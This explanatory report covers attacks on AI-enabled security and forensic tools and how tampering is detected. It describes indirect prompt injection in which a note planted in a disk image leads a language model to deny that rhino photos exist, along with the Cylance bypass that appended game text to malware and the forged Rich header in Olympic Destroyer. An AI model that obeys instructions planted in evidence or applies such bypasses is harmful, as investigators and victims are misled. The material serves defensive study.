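# How Adversaries Subvert AI-Enabled Security and Forensic Tools, and How Tampering Is Detected

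## Automated investigation and the adversary who knows the tool

Digital investigators work out what happened on computers and networks from the traces that people and programs leave. Some work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor an organisation's alerts and respond to them, often while an intruder is still inside. Others are forensic examiners, who study copied or seized devices, usually after the event and sometimes for a court. Both groups have far more material than they can read, so they leave much of the triage (the first sorting of alerts, files or evidence by whether they need attention) to software and, lately, to language models.

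An adversary gains a good deal from knowing how automated investigation software sorts alerts. Often nobody looks at an alert again after the software closes it, so an intruder who can get the software to close it doesn't need to fool a person.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "reader" for anything that processes evidence, including a deterministic tool (software that follows fixed rules, such as a parser or a file extractor), a human examiner, or a language model. The same file can look different to each reader, and the paper calls this difference a perception gap.

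### One alert, from the laptop to the report

When an employee opens an attachment and a suspicious file lands on the laptop, the first program to react is endpoint detection, software on each device that watches files and running processes. Microsoft's Defender products are a well-documented example. According to Microsoft's *Run automated investigations and responses*, an alert creates an incident, which can start an automated investigation that labels each piece of evidence as malicious, suspicious, or no threats found.

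How the software responds to a verdict depends on its settings. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation, which has been the default for new Defender for Endpoint customers since August 2020. Under that setting, the software acts on a malicious verdict at once, for instance by quarantining the file or isolating the laptop, and staff can undo the action if it was a mistake. After a suspicious verdict, it waits for a person's approval, and after "no threats found" it takes no action. For email, a person must approve every action by default, though Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* explains how administrators can now let some actions run unattended.

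A wrong "no threats found" verdict is much harder to notice than a wrong "malicious" one, because it leaves no action for anyone to review. When a tool wrongly calls a file malicious, somebody loses the file and complains. Most intruders would therefore want suppression, which means making a tool omit a true finding or label it harmless.

Alerts from the laptop and many other detectors flow into a log store called a SIEM (security information and event management system). It applies fixed rules to incoming log lines to determine which become alerts. The rules are broad, so most alerts are harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the load on analysts at tens of thousands of alerts a day. First-tier staff close or escalate each alert, and a closed alert may get no further review.

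Vendors now want language models to do this first-tier work. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an industry moving from chatbots that answer analysts' questions towards agents, which are language models that plan steps and call tools by themselves. One prototype, in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), decides whether to escalate or close an alert and gives a reason. It can only read data, and a control layer logs every decision. In a test on six synthetic alerts, it caught every attack, while a fixed-rule baseline caught three quarters of them. The test was too small to support strong conclusions.

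Tsegai and colleagues ran a much larger test. They replayed four days of recorded company telemetry, containing a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. Each agent started from one alert and had to choose its own searches. The test compared five standard ways to organise an agent's reasoning. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Empty searches contributed heavily to these misses. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty result as grounds for closing an alert, although it shows only that one particular search found nothing.

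Nobody was trying to deceive the agents in that test. An adversary who had read the results would presumably try to make the likely searches return nothing. The 40% figure should not be generalized too far, though, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. A redesigned system by Tsegai and colleagues, with a separate challenger and judge, also missed only 3.1%, while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

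If the triage model escalates, an examiner copies the laptop's disk and records a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The examiner then loads the copy into a forensic suite such as Autopsy, which extracts files, indexes keywords and sorts pictures. The suite's parsers automatically determine what counts as text, and therefore what a search can find. A language model attached to the suite may do anything from translating the examiner's question into a command to planning the whole analysis.

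The tool may also draft the report. Breitinger and colleagues regard reporting as the most important stage because everyone relies on the report. Automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less than one's own work, makes the examiner less likely to review the draft carefully. When the examiner signs the report and the case closes, the hash still matches, which is good evidence that nobody altered the copy but doesn't show that anyone interpreted it correctly.

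### Anti-forensics

Researchers were studying adversaries who interfere with investigations before any of these products existed. Harris (2006), seeking a definition the field could agree on, described anti-forensics as "any attempts to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence" to the forensic process. He categorised these attempts by whether the adversary destroys evidence, hides it, eliminates its source or counterfeits it. In *Anti-Forensics*, a conference poster from the same year, Rogers defined the term as attempts to harm the existence, amount or quality of evidence from a crime scene, or to make its analysis difficult or impossible. Rogers listed data hiding, artefact wiping, trail obfuscation, and attacks against the forensic process or its tools.

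Harris's list lacks that last category, although his definition has room for it. In plain terms, anti-forensics is any attempt to make evidence unavailable, misleading or useless to an investigation. A forensic suite that crashes, or that an attacker controls, makes evidence useless without anyone touching it. Rogers also warned, "The more automated the tool the more susceptible it is to attack!" The poster's advice was to log tool errors and not to automate everything by default. Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016) later extended these categories after sorting 308 anti-forensic tools.

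Researchers have probably given attacks on tools less attention than they deserve. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a structured literature review), narrowed 12,853 search results to 123 papers published between 2004 and 2024. About half concern data storage. Falsifying or manipulating data is the most common technique, with 42 papers, while 25 papers deal with attacks on forensic tools or methods. Three deal with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels them. Schneider and colleagues found no anti-forensic work on AI, either as the subject of an investigation or as the investigator's tool. This is partly because their search ended in July 2024, but chatbots were already widely used by then.

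The field also leans towards defence. Of the 123 papers, 57 present only countermeasures, 36 only anti-forensic techniques, and 30 both. Just three are meant to help developers test their tools. Schneider and colleagues contrast this with IT security, where people routinely attack their own products to harden them. Four papers discuss ethics.

Schneider and colleagues separate anti-forensics from ordinary technical obstacles by intent. A cloud provider that deletes old data to save money creates an obstacle, whereas a hacker who runs a tool to delete log files practises anti-forensics. They also excluded many papers about malware, because malware that hides from antivirus software is usually trying to stay unnoticed rather than to hinder a particular investigation. They suggest calling this "anti-incident response" instead. The distinction makes sense for a literature review but is harder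 to maintain in a SOC, where the alert that malware avoids triggering would have been the first piece of evidence in a later investigation.

### What the adversary can know

Attackers can easily study security and forensic products because vendors sell them widely and some, such as Autopsy, are free. An attacker can install a copy and repeatedly change and retest a file until the tool's verdict changes. The testing happens on the attacker's own machine, so the victim sees none of the failed attempts. Before using the attack on anyone, the attacker can also measure its success rate, the share of trials in which the tool produced the result the attacker wanted.

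*Anti-Forensics*, a 2007 conference paper by Garfinkel, points out that an attacker who has a forensic tool, or knows how it works, can craft data that triggers its bugs. One of its examples needs no bug in the usual sense. Attackers had a program that hid data in "bad blocks", the areas a disk marks as damaged, which The Coroner's Toolkit, an early forensic suite, did not examine. This failed against The Sleuth Kit, an updated version of the same suite that did examine bad blocks, so the attack depended on knowing both the product and the version.

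For language models, Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- With no knowledge, the adversary knows only that an investigation might happen.
- With partial knowledge, the adversary knows the type of tool, for example that a summarising model will process the chat logs.
- With full knowledge, the adversary knows the exact product, model, system prompts (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) and workflow.

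An adversary at the first level can get close to the full knowledge of the last by correctly guessing which commercial forensic product is in use, because the product ships the same prompts and workflows to all its users. This requires no access to the investigation. Breitinger and colleagues note that the version must also match, since prompts probably change with each release, and that an adversary who cannot guess the product needs an attack that works across several.

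### Instructions inside the evidence

Language models add a weakness that older tools did not have, because they receive instructions and the material they are working on through the same channel, and nothing in their design guarantees that they will keep the two apart. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. Breitinger and colleagues built a harmless example, a disk image containing two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text note. The note contained a claim that the animals were triceratopses and an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label. When asked whether the case contained any pictures of rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. It could not check the photographs because the forensic suite passed it only text. Database programmers dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, by using queries that separate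 commands from data by construction, but existing guardrails for language models only reduce the chance that an injection will succeed.

### Zero trust, and trusting the checker

Security architects already have a doctrine, zero trust, for environments where an attacker may be present. It grants no user, device or program trust based on its location, and it checks each request. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. NIST and 24 collaborators later built example systems based on it in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*.

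Rose and colleagues explain the idea with an airport, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Older company networks worked in much the same way, so an intruder who got past the outer defences could move around freely. A zero trust design makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each resource. The policy engine grants, denies or revokes access for each request, using company policy and data such as whether the device has current software updates. The policy administrator then carries out the decision by opening or shutting the connection.

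This arrangement depends heavily on the policy engine and the policy administrator, and the list of threats in the publication's fifth section begins with subversion of the decision process. Rose and colleagues warn that a human administrator who can configure the engine's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes, and that a compromised policy administrator could allow access to resources that should be off limits. They recommend configuring and monitoring both components properly, and logging and auditing every configuration change. The log helps only if it is tamper-evident, meaning that if the person who made a change later alters the record, others can detect the alteration even though they cannot prevent it.

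Two other entries on the list apply closely to automated investigation. The first is that stored monitoring data, which an organisation keeps for forensics among other purposes, becomes a target because attackers can use it to learn how the network is structured. The second concerns AI and other software agents that administer security in place of a person. Rose and colleagues name false positives and false negatives as the biggest risk, and they recommend regular retuning. They also foresee an attacker tricking an agent into granting access or performing a task, or stealing its credentials to impersonate it. Agents may be easier to impersonate than people, since an agent may need only an access key while a person must pass several checks. The 2020 text offers no specific countermeasure for attackers tricking an agent.

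Zero trust does not by itself solve the problem of hostile evidence. The policy engine checks who is requesting access and from what device. It does not determine whether a log line is true or contains an instruction meant for a language model, and an authorised web server can record a line that an attacker wrote. The SIEM, the triage agent and the forensic suite hold a position in an investigation similar to the policy engine's, so they are also part of what people have to trust.

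### Three routes to a wrong answer

Breitinger and colleagues list four ways an adversary can interfere with an analysis: through the evidence, the examiner (by bribery, for example), the software, or the model's training. Classifying attacks by what happens to the tool is more useful for comparing real cases, because it helps the defender know where to look.

An adversary can shape the input so that a tool working as its makers intended reaches the wrong conclusion. Examples include the forged clues in the Olympic Destroyer malware of 2018 and the text that researchers added to malicious files in 2019 to get them past the classifier of the security company Cylance. The adversary needs to know how the evidence will be weighed but does not need a software flaw. Inspecting the tool will not expose the problem, since nothing is wrong with it, but a comparison with evidence that the adversary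 did not control might.

An adversary can also use a tool's input to disable the tool or make it act for the attacker. Garfinkel cites a compression bomb, a small archive that expands enormously when a tool unpacks it, and a flaw in the network analysis program tcpdump that let an attacker run code by sending crafted traffic. The 2021 case of Cellebrite, whose software extracts data from phones, follows this pattern. Prompt injection mostly does too, and Breitinger and colleagues class it with the older attacks on forensic tools. However, it is not always clearly distinct from the first route. If an adversary plants a sentence saying that somebody has already verified a file as irrelevant, a human reader can check the claim, but a language model may treat it as an instruction. Breitinger and colleagues concede that a defender cannot tell from the content alone whether it will work as a claim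 or an instruction.

The adversary can also leave the evidence alone and replace the tool with a different program or a doctored update, as happened to the security scanner Trivy in March 2026. Examining the evidence more carefully doesn't help when the attacker supplied the program that reads it. The defender has to check the software's provenance instead, meaning a verifiable record of where it came from and what was done to it before it ran.

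## Olympic Destroyer, 2018: forged clues in malware

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers supporting the Games. Display monitors and Wi-Fi stopped working, and the official website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets. Ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort also stopped. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) reports thousands of disrupted computers, while The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics* reports hundreds.

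The security company Kaspersky examined one of the affected hotel servers and published its findings on its research blog, Securelist, in March 2018. The post, *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, describes a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. It collected passwords on each computer and used them to reach others. A separate component, the wiper, spent an hour overwriting files on shared network drives, then deleted backups and event logs and left the computer unable to start. The wiper did not erase the malware itself, and people uploaded copies on the day of the attack to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus products.

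### The suspects

Malware authors reuse code, so analysts often try to identify who wrote a new program by comparing it with a library of older malware. Several companies have software that does this automatically. For Olympic Destroyer, the comparisons pointed to multiple possible authors.

Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, first noticed techniques resembling those of NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive programs from 2017. Intezer, an Israeli company with its own code-similarity software, then announced links to Chinese hacking groups. It found that 18.5% of the code also appeared in a password-stealing tool used by the group APT3. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because APT3's tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Intezer also found a function that generates encryption keys, which it had previously seen only in the malware of another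 group, APT10.

Microsoft's security team announced that the malware used EternalRomance, a known method of breaking into Windows, and withdrew the announcement a couple of days later. Cisco Talos found that the malware loaded some data structures taken from a public demonstration of a related method, EternalBlue, but never used them. Cisco Talos thought they were more likely a trap for analysts than remnants of an abandoned feature.

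Other clues pointed to the Lazarus group, which researchers associate with North Korea. The malware looked for a file whose name resembled those used in the 2016 theft from a bank in Bangladesh. Researchers attribute that theft to Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. The wiper also destroyed files in much the same way as Bluenoroff's. However, researchers had already published the file names and the wiping function, so anyone could have imitated them.

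Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, named no culprit. It suggested that so many unrelated overlaps might indicate a false flag, an operation that attackers disguise as someone else's.

Kaspersky's similarity software then produced what looked like much better evidence. It found a 100% match between the wiper's Rich header and known Lazarus components, and no match with any other file known to the company, clean or malicious.

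### What the Rich header records

When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's Visual Studio, a compiler turns each source file into machine code and a linker joins the pieces. The linker also writes a short record of the tools that made the pieces, called the Rich header, near the start of the finished file. Microsoft has never officially documented this header. Each entry contains a tool's ID number, its build version, and the number of items it contributed. For example, a program with three C++ source files will have an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three.

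The linker scrambles the list with a checksum but stores that checksum at the end of the header, so anyone who knows the format can unscramble the list.

Two unrelated projects are unlikely to have the same tools, versions and counts, so an identical header suggests that the same people built both programs, or at least that both came from the same project. The header also survives changes that would confuse a comparison of the code. But Windows doesn't need the header to run a program, so a forger can paste in someone else's and the malware will still work.

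The match was persuasive partly because it was so rare. But a rare match is evidence of a common origin only if nobody copied the header, and a copied header matches just as well as a genuine one.

### Kaspersky's refutation

Kaspersky found the match on 13 February but did not announce it. Some of its researchers doubted that Lazarus had a motive, and the malware did not fit the group's habits. Lazarus protected hidden parts of its programs with passwords of at least 30 characters and kept those passwords out of the malware, whereas Olympic Destroyer used the password "123" and stored it in the program. These differences did not rule Lazarus out, but the doubts led someone to check the header by hand. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov with noticing the mismatch.

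*The devil's in the Rich header*, the technical account published on Securelist, begins by decoding the header. It listed three C++ items and eleven C items from Visual Studio 6, along with some library items from the 2003 version. This combination is believable for an old project that needed a few newer Windows functions, and it fitted the contents of the Bluenoroff file with the same header.

They then compared the header with the contents of the wiper and found that the two did not match. The wiper contained references to mscoree.dll, a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. To find the real compiler, the researchers compared programs built with different versions of Visual Studio. The best evidence was the startup function, standard code that the build tools add to run before the programmer's own code. Only Visual Studio 2010 adds the version found in the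 wiper.

A mixture of old and new parts could not explain the mismatch. A standard linker would have listed any 2010 tools used, but the header had no 2010 entries. The header also listed Visual Studio 6 code that was missing from the program. For comparison, Kaspersky gives the header of a nearly identical program built from the wiper's decompiled code with Visual Studio 2010. It lists 58 C items instead of eleven and 14 C++ items instead of three, all from the 2010 tools. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Bluenoroff file.

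Kaspersky found another copy of the wiper, which somebody in France had uploaded to a scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. This copy had no one-hour delay, and its Rich header looked genuine. Its compilation time was 10:42, while the attack on the hotels had begun at about 9:00 GMT. Kaspersky believes the attackers wanted faster results before the ceremony, rebuilt the wiper in a hurry, and forgot to add the false header. Kaspersky acknowledges that a compilation time is also easy to fake, but the scanning service recorded the upload time.

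### The official attribution

Kaspersky had shown that the header was false, but not who put it there. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the true attribution an open question. The attackers had used an internet privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before, but someone could have been framing Sofacy too.

In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call this unit Sandworm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that the defendants and others deliberately imitated the malware of other groups, including Lazarus, in a "false flag" operation. The alleged motive was revenge against the International Olympic Committee for barring Russian athletes from competing under their flag because of state-sponsored doping. The UK government's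 *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) stated that the unit had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, and that the government was at least 95% confident in the attribution. The indictment does not establish guilt, and Moscow has denied the allegations.

If the official account is right, one of the earliest comparisons, between Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya, was also right. The indictment alleges that two of the defendants, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, worked on both. But Kaspersky had good reasons to discount the resemblance in 2018, since the code differed and security blogs had already discussed the techniques. Analysts who had only the malware could not reliably tell this true clue from the several false ones. Cisco Talos had warned against attributing attacks from software alone, and had suggested that organisations with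 intelligence sources might know more but be reluctant to share it.

### Why one contradiction can be enough

The attackers copied the header perfectly but did not change the startup code to match. A forger who changes one trace has to find and alter every other trace that depends on it, because an examiner can detect the forgery from a single contradiction that has no innocent explanation.

Several clues pointing the same way can be worth less than they seem. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) discusses the C-Scale, which rates evidence by how many independent sources agree and how well they resist tampering. The file name, the wiping function and the header all pointed to Lazarus, but the same attackers had written all three. They also controlled the startup code, but the program uses that code, so it is harder to replace than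 a header that Windows ignores.

### Experiments with forged evidence

Malware is unusual evidence because the adversary writes all of it. Researchers have also tested whether people can forge ordinary evidence, such as a copy of a disk, without an examiner noticing.

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) gave graduate students a disk image and asked them to make it look as if someone had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures. The students could change anything on the disk with any tool. Each student then received an image from a pool of forgeries and originals and had to decide which it was. In a second round, they could alter the disk only through a program they had written in advance.

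In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) moved the experiment to main memory, which holds a running computer's temporary data. The students received a memory image from a fictional suspect's laptop and had to plant traces of a connection to a server that sold drugs. Teams at a forensics conference later judged images from the same pool. In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) returned to disk images but asked students to remove evidence of a website visit.

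| Task | Judges | Forgeries identified | Originals identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit, full control (Freiling and Hösch) | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Add a website visit by program only (Freiling and Hösch) | 6 students | all | all |
| Add a connection to memory (Schneider and colleagues, 2020) | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Same task | 5 conference teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
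| Remove a website visit (Schneider and colleagues, 2022) | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Same task, clearer instructions | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Same task | 14 conference teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Examiners did well at detecting forgeries when the forger had to add something. The contradictions that exposed the memory forgeries were often small. One student changed the times in the record of typed commands but not the start time of the process that ran them. Another swapped the two port numbers of the invented connection. On the disk images, most examiners found the forgery through log files, and some forgers had left their tampering scripts behind.

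Forging was also slow. Students spent an average of 927 minutes, more than 15 hours, on each memory forgery, and student examiners needed an average of 375 minutes to expose one. Disk forgeries took an average of 532 minutes to make, and Forensic Focus' *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, a transcript of Hösch's conference talk, gives an average of 680 minutes to detect one. The two disk averages cover different sets, because thirteen students made forgeries and examiners judged only six of them, so they do not necessarily contradict Freiling and Hösch's finding that detection took less effort than forging.

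The two experiments gave opposite results on whether extra effort helps the forger. On disks, forgeries that took longer to make also took longer to detect, while in memory the trend went the other way. Neither trend means much, because one comparison covered only six forgeries and the other only ten. However, the two students whose memory forgeries succeeded had spent more time on them than the other students spent on theirs.

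The results for removing evidence are much weaker. The conference teams judged 64 of 101 images correctly, when guessing would have got about half right, and they called more than a third of the originals forgeries. Students in the repeated experiment caught 19 of 21 forgeries on the same task, so the conference results don't establish that removal is easier to hide. It might be, since an examiner has to know what should be there to notice that it is gone. The conference was a timed contest that rewarded confident answers, and some teams guessed. In the first student experiment, the researchers had to change the background story partway through because the students had understood the task differently. Schneider and colleagues regard both attempts as failed experiments and draw no statistical conclusions from them.

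They attribute the difficulty of forging to metadata (data about data, such as timestamps and references between files), because each change requires another. Correcting one timestamp can make it conflict with the next. The two best teams in the removal contest disagreed about whether a perfect forgery is possible, with one believing it was, given enough effort.

The forger in these experiments could edit a stored copy at leisure, which many real intruders can't do. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) studied ten students who had to reverse the apparent order of two events on a running Windows computer. Tampering with a running computer creates new evidence. The paper calls contradictions in the altered data first-order traces, and signs of the tampering itself, such as evidence that someone ran a tool for changing timestamps,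 second-order traces. The students knew this and tried to remove the evidence, but because their time and knowledge were limited, they concentrated on the traces that were easiest to change.

### Where consistency checks fail

An inconsistency does not always mean tampering. In the 2018 experiment, the student who wrongly called an original disk a forgery had spent longer on it than almost anyone else. The student had found log entries showing that time synchronisation was off. The researchers could not explain this, but it had nothing to do with tampering. A file date of 1 January 1970 may come from a forger or from a program that never set the date, because many computers count time from that day.

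False alarms matter more when forgeries are rare. About half the images in the experiments were forgeries, and the participants knew to look for them. An automated check that performed as well as the five teams on the memory task would catch 82% of forgeries and wrongly flag about 9% of originals. If one item in a hundred were forged, fewer than one in ten of its warnings would be correct. The Rich header check should do much better, since an ordinary build would not produce that contradiction. Many checks on timestamps and missing files probably would not do much better.

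A more careful forger can also avoid the contradiction. If the attackers had actually built the wiper with Visual Studio 6, its header and code would have agreed. Six students in the memory experiment took roughly this approach. They set up a new computer to fit the story, copied its memory, and corrected the details that were still wrong. One of the two forgeries that fooled the student examiners came from this group. Cryptographic hashes and hash-linked logs don't help here, because they protect evidence only from the moment someone records it.

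Checking the Rich header against the startup code is easy to automate and would catch anyone who repeated the 2018 forgery. But Securelist published the method in detail, so an attacker can run the same check before releasing the malware. Securelist considered several motives, including that the operation was an experiment in making better false flags, so the attackers may have wanted to see how researchers would respond.

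Once analysts rely on a check for forgery, a group could fail it on purpose by putting a clumsy forgery of its own fingerprint into its malware, so that analysts would conclude that someone was framing it. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had done this and thought it unlikely, because the group had no apparent motive, the trick did not fit its usual methods, and researchers might never notice something so elaborate. The header could not settle the question. Kaspersky's evidence from outside the malware was more useful for tracing the attackers. It included the hotel's network connection log and a hosting reseller's record of who had rented the attackers' server. The customer's name was probably false, but the reseller had also recorded the address from which the customer last logged in.

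## Cylance, 2019: a malware classifier fooled by added text

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built on machine learning, to treat malicious files as harmless. They copied text from a computer game and added it to the end of the files, and the product counted that text as evidence that the files were harmless. The text contained no instructions, unlike the text that malware authors later addressed to language models.

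### From features to a verdict

Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known malware, so a new or slightly altered program can get past it. A machine-learning detector instead estimates how closely a file resembles malware in general. A parser extracts features from the file, such as its number of sections, the date in its header, the Windows functions it uses and the readable text it contains. Developers train a model on many files already labelled malicious or harmless to determine how much each feature counts. The detector then combines a new file's features into a score and compares that score with a threshold.

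Suppose a detector gives each feature of a file a score, with positive numbers indicating malware, and blocks the file if the total is above 0. A malicious program injects code into other programs (+2.0), starts itself whenever the computer starts (+1.5) and has an odd date in its header (+0.5). Its total is +4.0, so the detector blocks it. The attacker then adds nine pieces of text that are common in harmless software, each worth −0.5. These lower the total by 4.5 to −0.5, so the detector lets the file through. The program never uses the added text, so it can still do the same damage.

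Most modern detectors compute more than a single sum, but the added complexity does not necessarily protect them. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a neural network that takes a list of present and absent features starts by adding up one column of learned weights for each present feature. Some of these weights are negative, so added features can cancel the evidence of malice before it reaches the later layers.

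The weakness was well known by 2019. More than twenty years ago, as Herzog and colleagues recount, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past filters by adding "good words" typical of legitimate email. Šrndić and Laskov later inserted content into malicious PDF files, which lowered the scores the detector PDFrate gave them from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

### Finding the bias

The Skylight Cyber researchers first turned on CylancePROTECT's detailed logging, which recorded a score for each file. Scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless, the reverse of the toy example. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, the password-stealing tool, scored −852. The researchers then wrote a small program that called the product's scoring component, so they could test any file on their own computer as often as they liked.

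They worked out from the code how the product scored files. It converted each file into about 7,000 feature values, which a neural network turned into 256 values, then another 256, and finally a single score. The product also held a few dozen reference points, which Cylance called centroids, each representing a family of programs that the company had decided to allow or block. If a file's features were close enough to a centroid, the product used the decision stored for that family instead of the network's score.

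Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance added this mechanism as a quick fix after the main model misclassified some programs. This is plausible, because mistakenly blocking a popular program would annoy many customers at once, and retraining a model takes time and may introduce new mistakes.

The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the allowed programs, but gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some very hard to change. The list was still useful because it included a well-known online game. They suspected that Cylance had later retrained the main model to recognise that game as harmless, in which case the model might have learned to put too much weight on the game's text. Text was also the easiest feature to add, since the product looked up every piece of readable text in a file, wherever it was.

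They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program and attached it to the altered Mimikatz. The score rose from −852 to 999. They then removed all the text that Cylance's model did not use, which left about 60 kilobytes.

Skylight Cyber reports that the added text fooled the product on all ten samples from a list of the most common malware of May 2019. In a larger test of 384 malicious files from online collections, the product classed 340 (88.54%) as harmless, with an average score of 750. The researchers had to add the text several times to get this result, because the product could detect more of the files when they added it only once. They also ran some of the modified programs on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, which did not stop the programs.

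The project, including the write-up, took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Once skilled researchers had found the bias, using it required no skill because the same text worked on almost any malicious program.

### Cylance's reply and fix

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first, because the researchers did not consider the problem a software vulnerability. Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), replied three days later that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. It had already corrected the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' computers within days. The fix had three parts:

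- The parser gained controls to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- The model gained a way to detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence.
- Developers removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that tracks software flaws, gives the method's reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The method did not work on every file, as BlackBerry said, but even at a 50% success rate, an attacker who could test files privately would soon have one that worked.

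Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the problem. The centre expected the patch to stop the published text from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this judgement on successful attacks against similar models for other tasks, such as face recognition, not on tests of the patched product. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition, but it had been unable to check the business edition.

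Windows does not load data added after the end of a program, so a detector might have exposed the original attack by scoring the file with and without that data and reporting a large difference. This check would not catch text hidden elsewhere in the file, and some legitimate programs also carry extra data at the end. More generally, the CERT Coordination Center recommended inspecting downloads with another tool on the network or mail server and continuing to use traditional detection methods alongside machine learning.

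### Monotonic classifiers

Another solution is to design the detector so that adding harmless content to a file cannot make it look less malicious. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) proposed this more than a year before the Cylance attack. In a monotonic classifier, raising any feature value never lowers the maliciousness score. An attacker who can only add features therefore cannot turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

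In the toy example, the simplest monotonic detector sets every negative weight to zero. The table includes two more files to show the drawback of this change.

| File | Suspicious features | Harmless-looking features | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Same malware with added text | +4.0 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| Legitimate installer | +2.5 | −3.5 | −1.0 | +2.5 |
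| Simpler malware | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The added text no longer helps the attacker, but at a threshold of 0 the monotonic detector also blocks the legitimate installer. Raising the threshold to 3.0 lets the installer through, but also the simpler malware. A real monotonic model would learn new weights instead of deleting the negative ones, but its operators would still have to choose between more false alarms and more missed malware.

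The guarantee also depends on choosing features that attackers can change in only one direction. Incer and colleagues kept eight of the thirteen feature categories from an earlier detector. They kept imported functions and file operations, for example, because an attacker can easily add unnecessary ones but may break the malware by removing those it needs. They dropped internet addresses, which an attacker can simply replace. A trusted company's digital signature is evidence that a file is harmless, and it is hard to obtain but easy to remove, so they made its absence a suspicious feature.

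Incer and colleagues tested the method with VirusTotal data on more than a million programs. Their first tests ignored dates, so a classifier could train on newer programs than those it was tested on. They then ran more realistic tests, training on older scans and testing on newer ones. In those tests, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier using all the features detected 74.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security.

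Running the two classifiers together and letting either one flag a file avoids much of this loss. One such combination detected 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker could not lower that figure by adding content. The other 17 percentage points came from the ordinary classifier alone and were still vulnerable to added content.

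Microsoft adopted this arrangement in its Defender product in late 2018. It reports that the monotonic models detect less malware overall, but one of them blocks malware on about 200,000 devices a month that no other model would have caught. Microsoft describes these models as key to preventing the game-text attack. The models also run on Microsoft's servers, so attackers cannot test files against them in private, as the Skylight Cyber researchers did with Cylance's.

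*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does while running. The estimated probability that the program is malware never falls as new lines arrive, so the program cannot hide suspicious activity by following it with harmless-looking activity.

### Proofs and newer results

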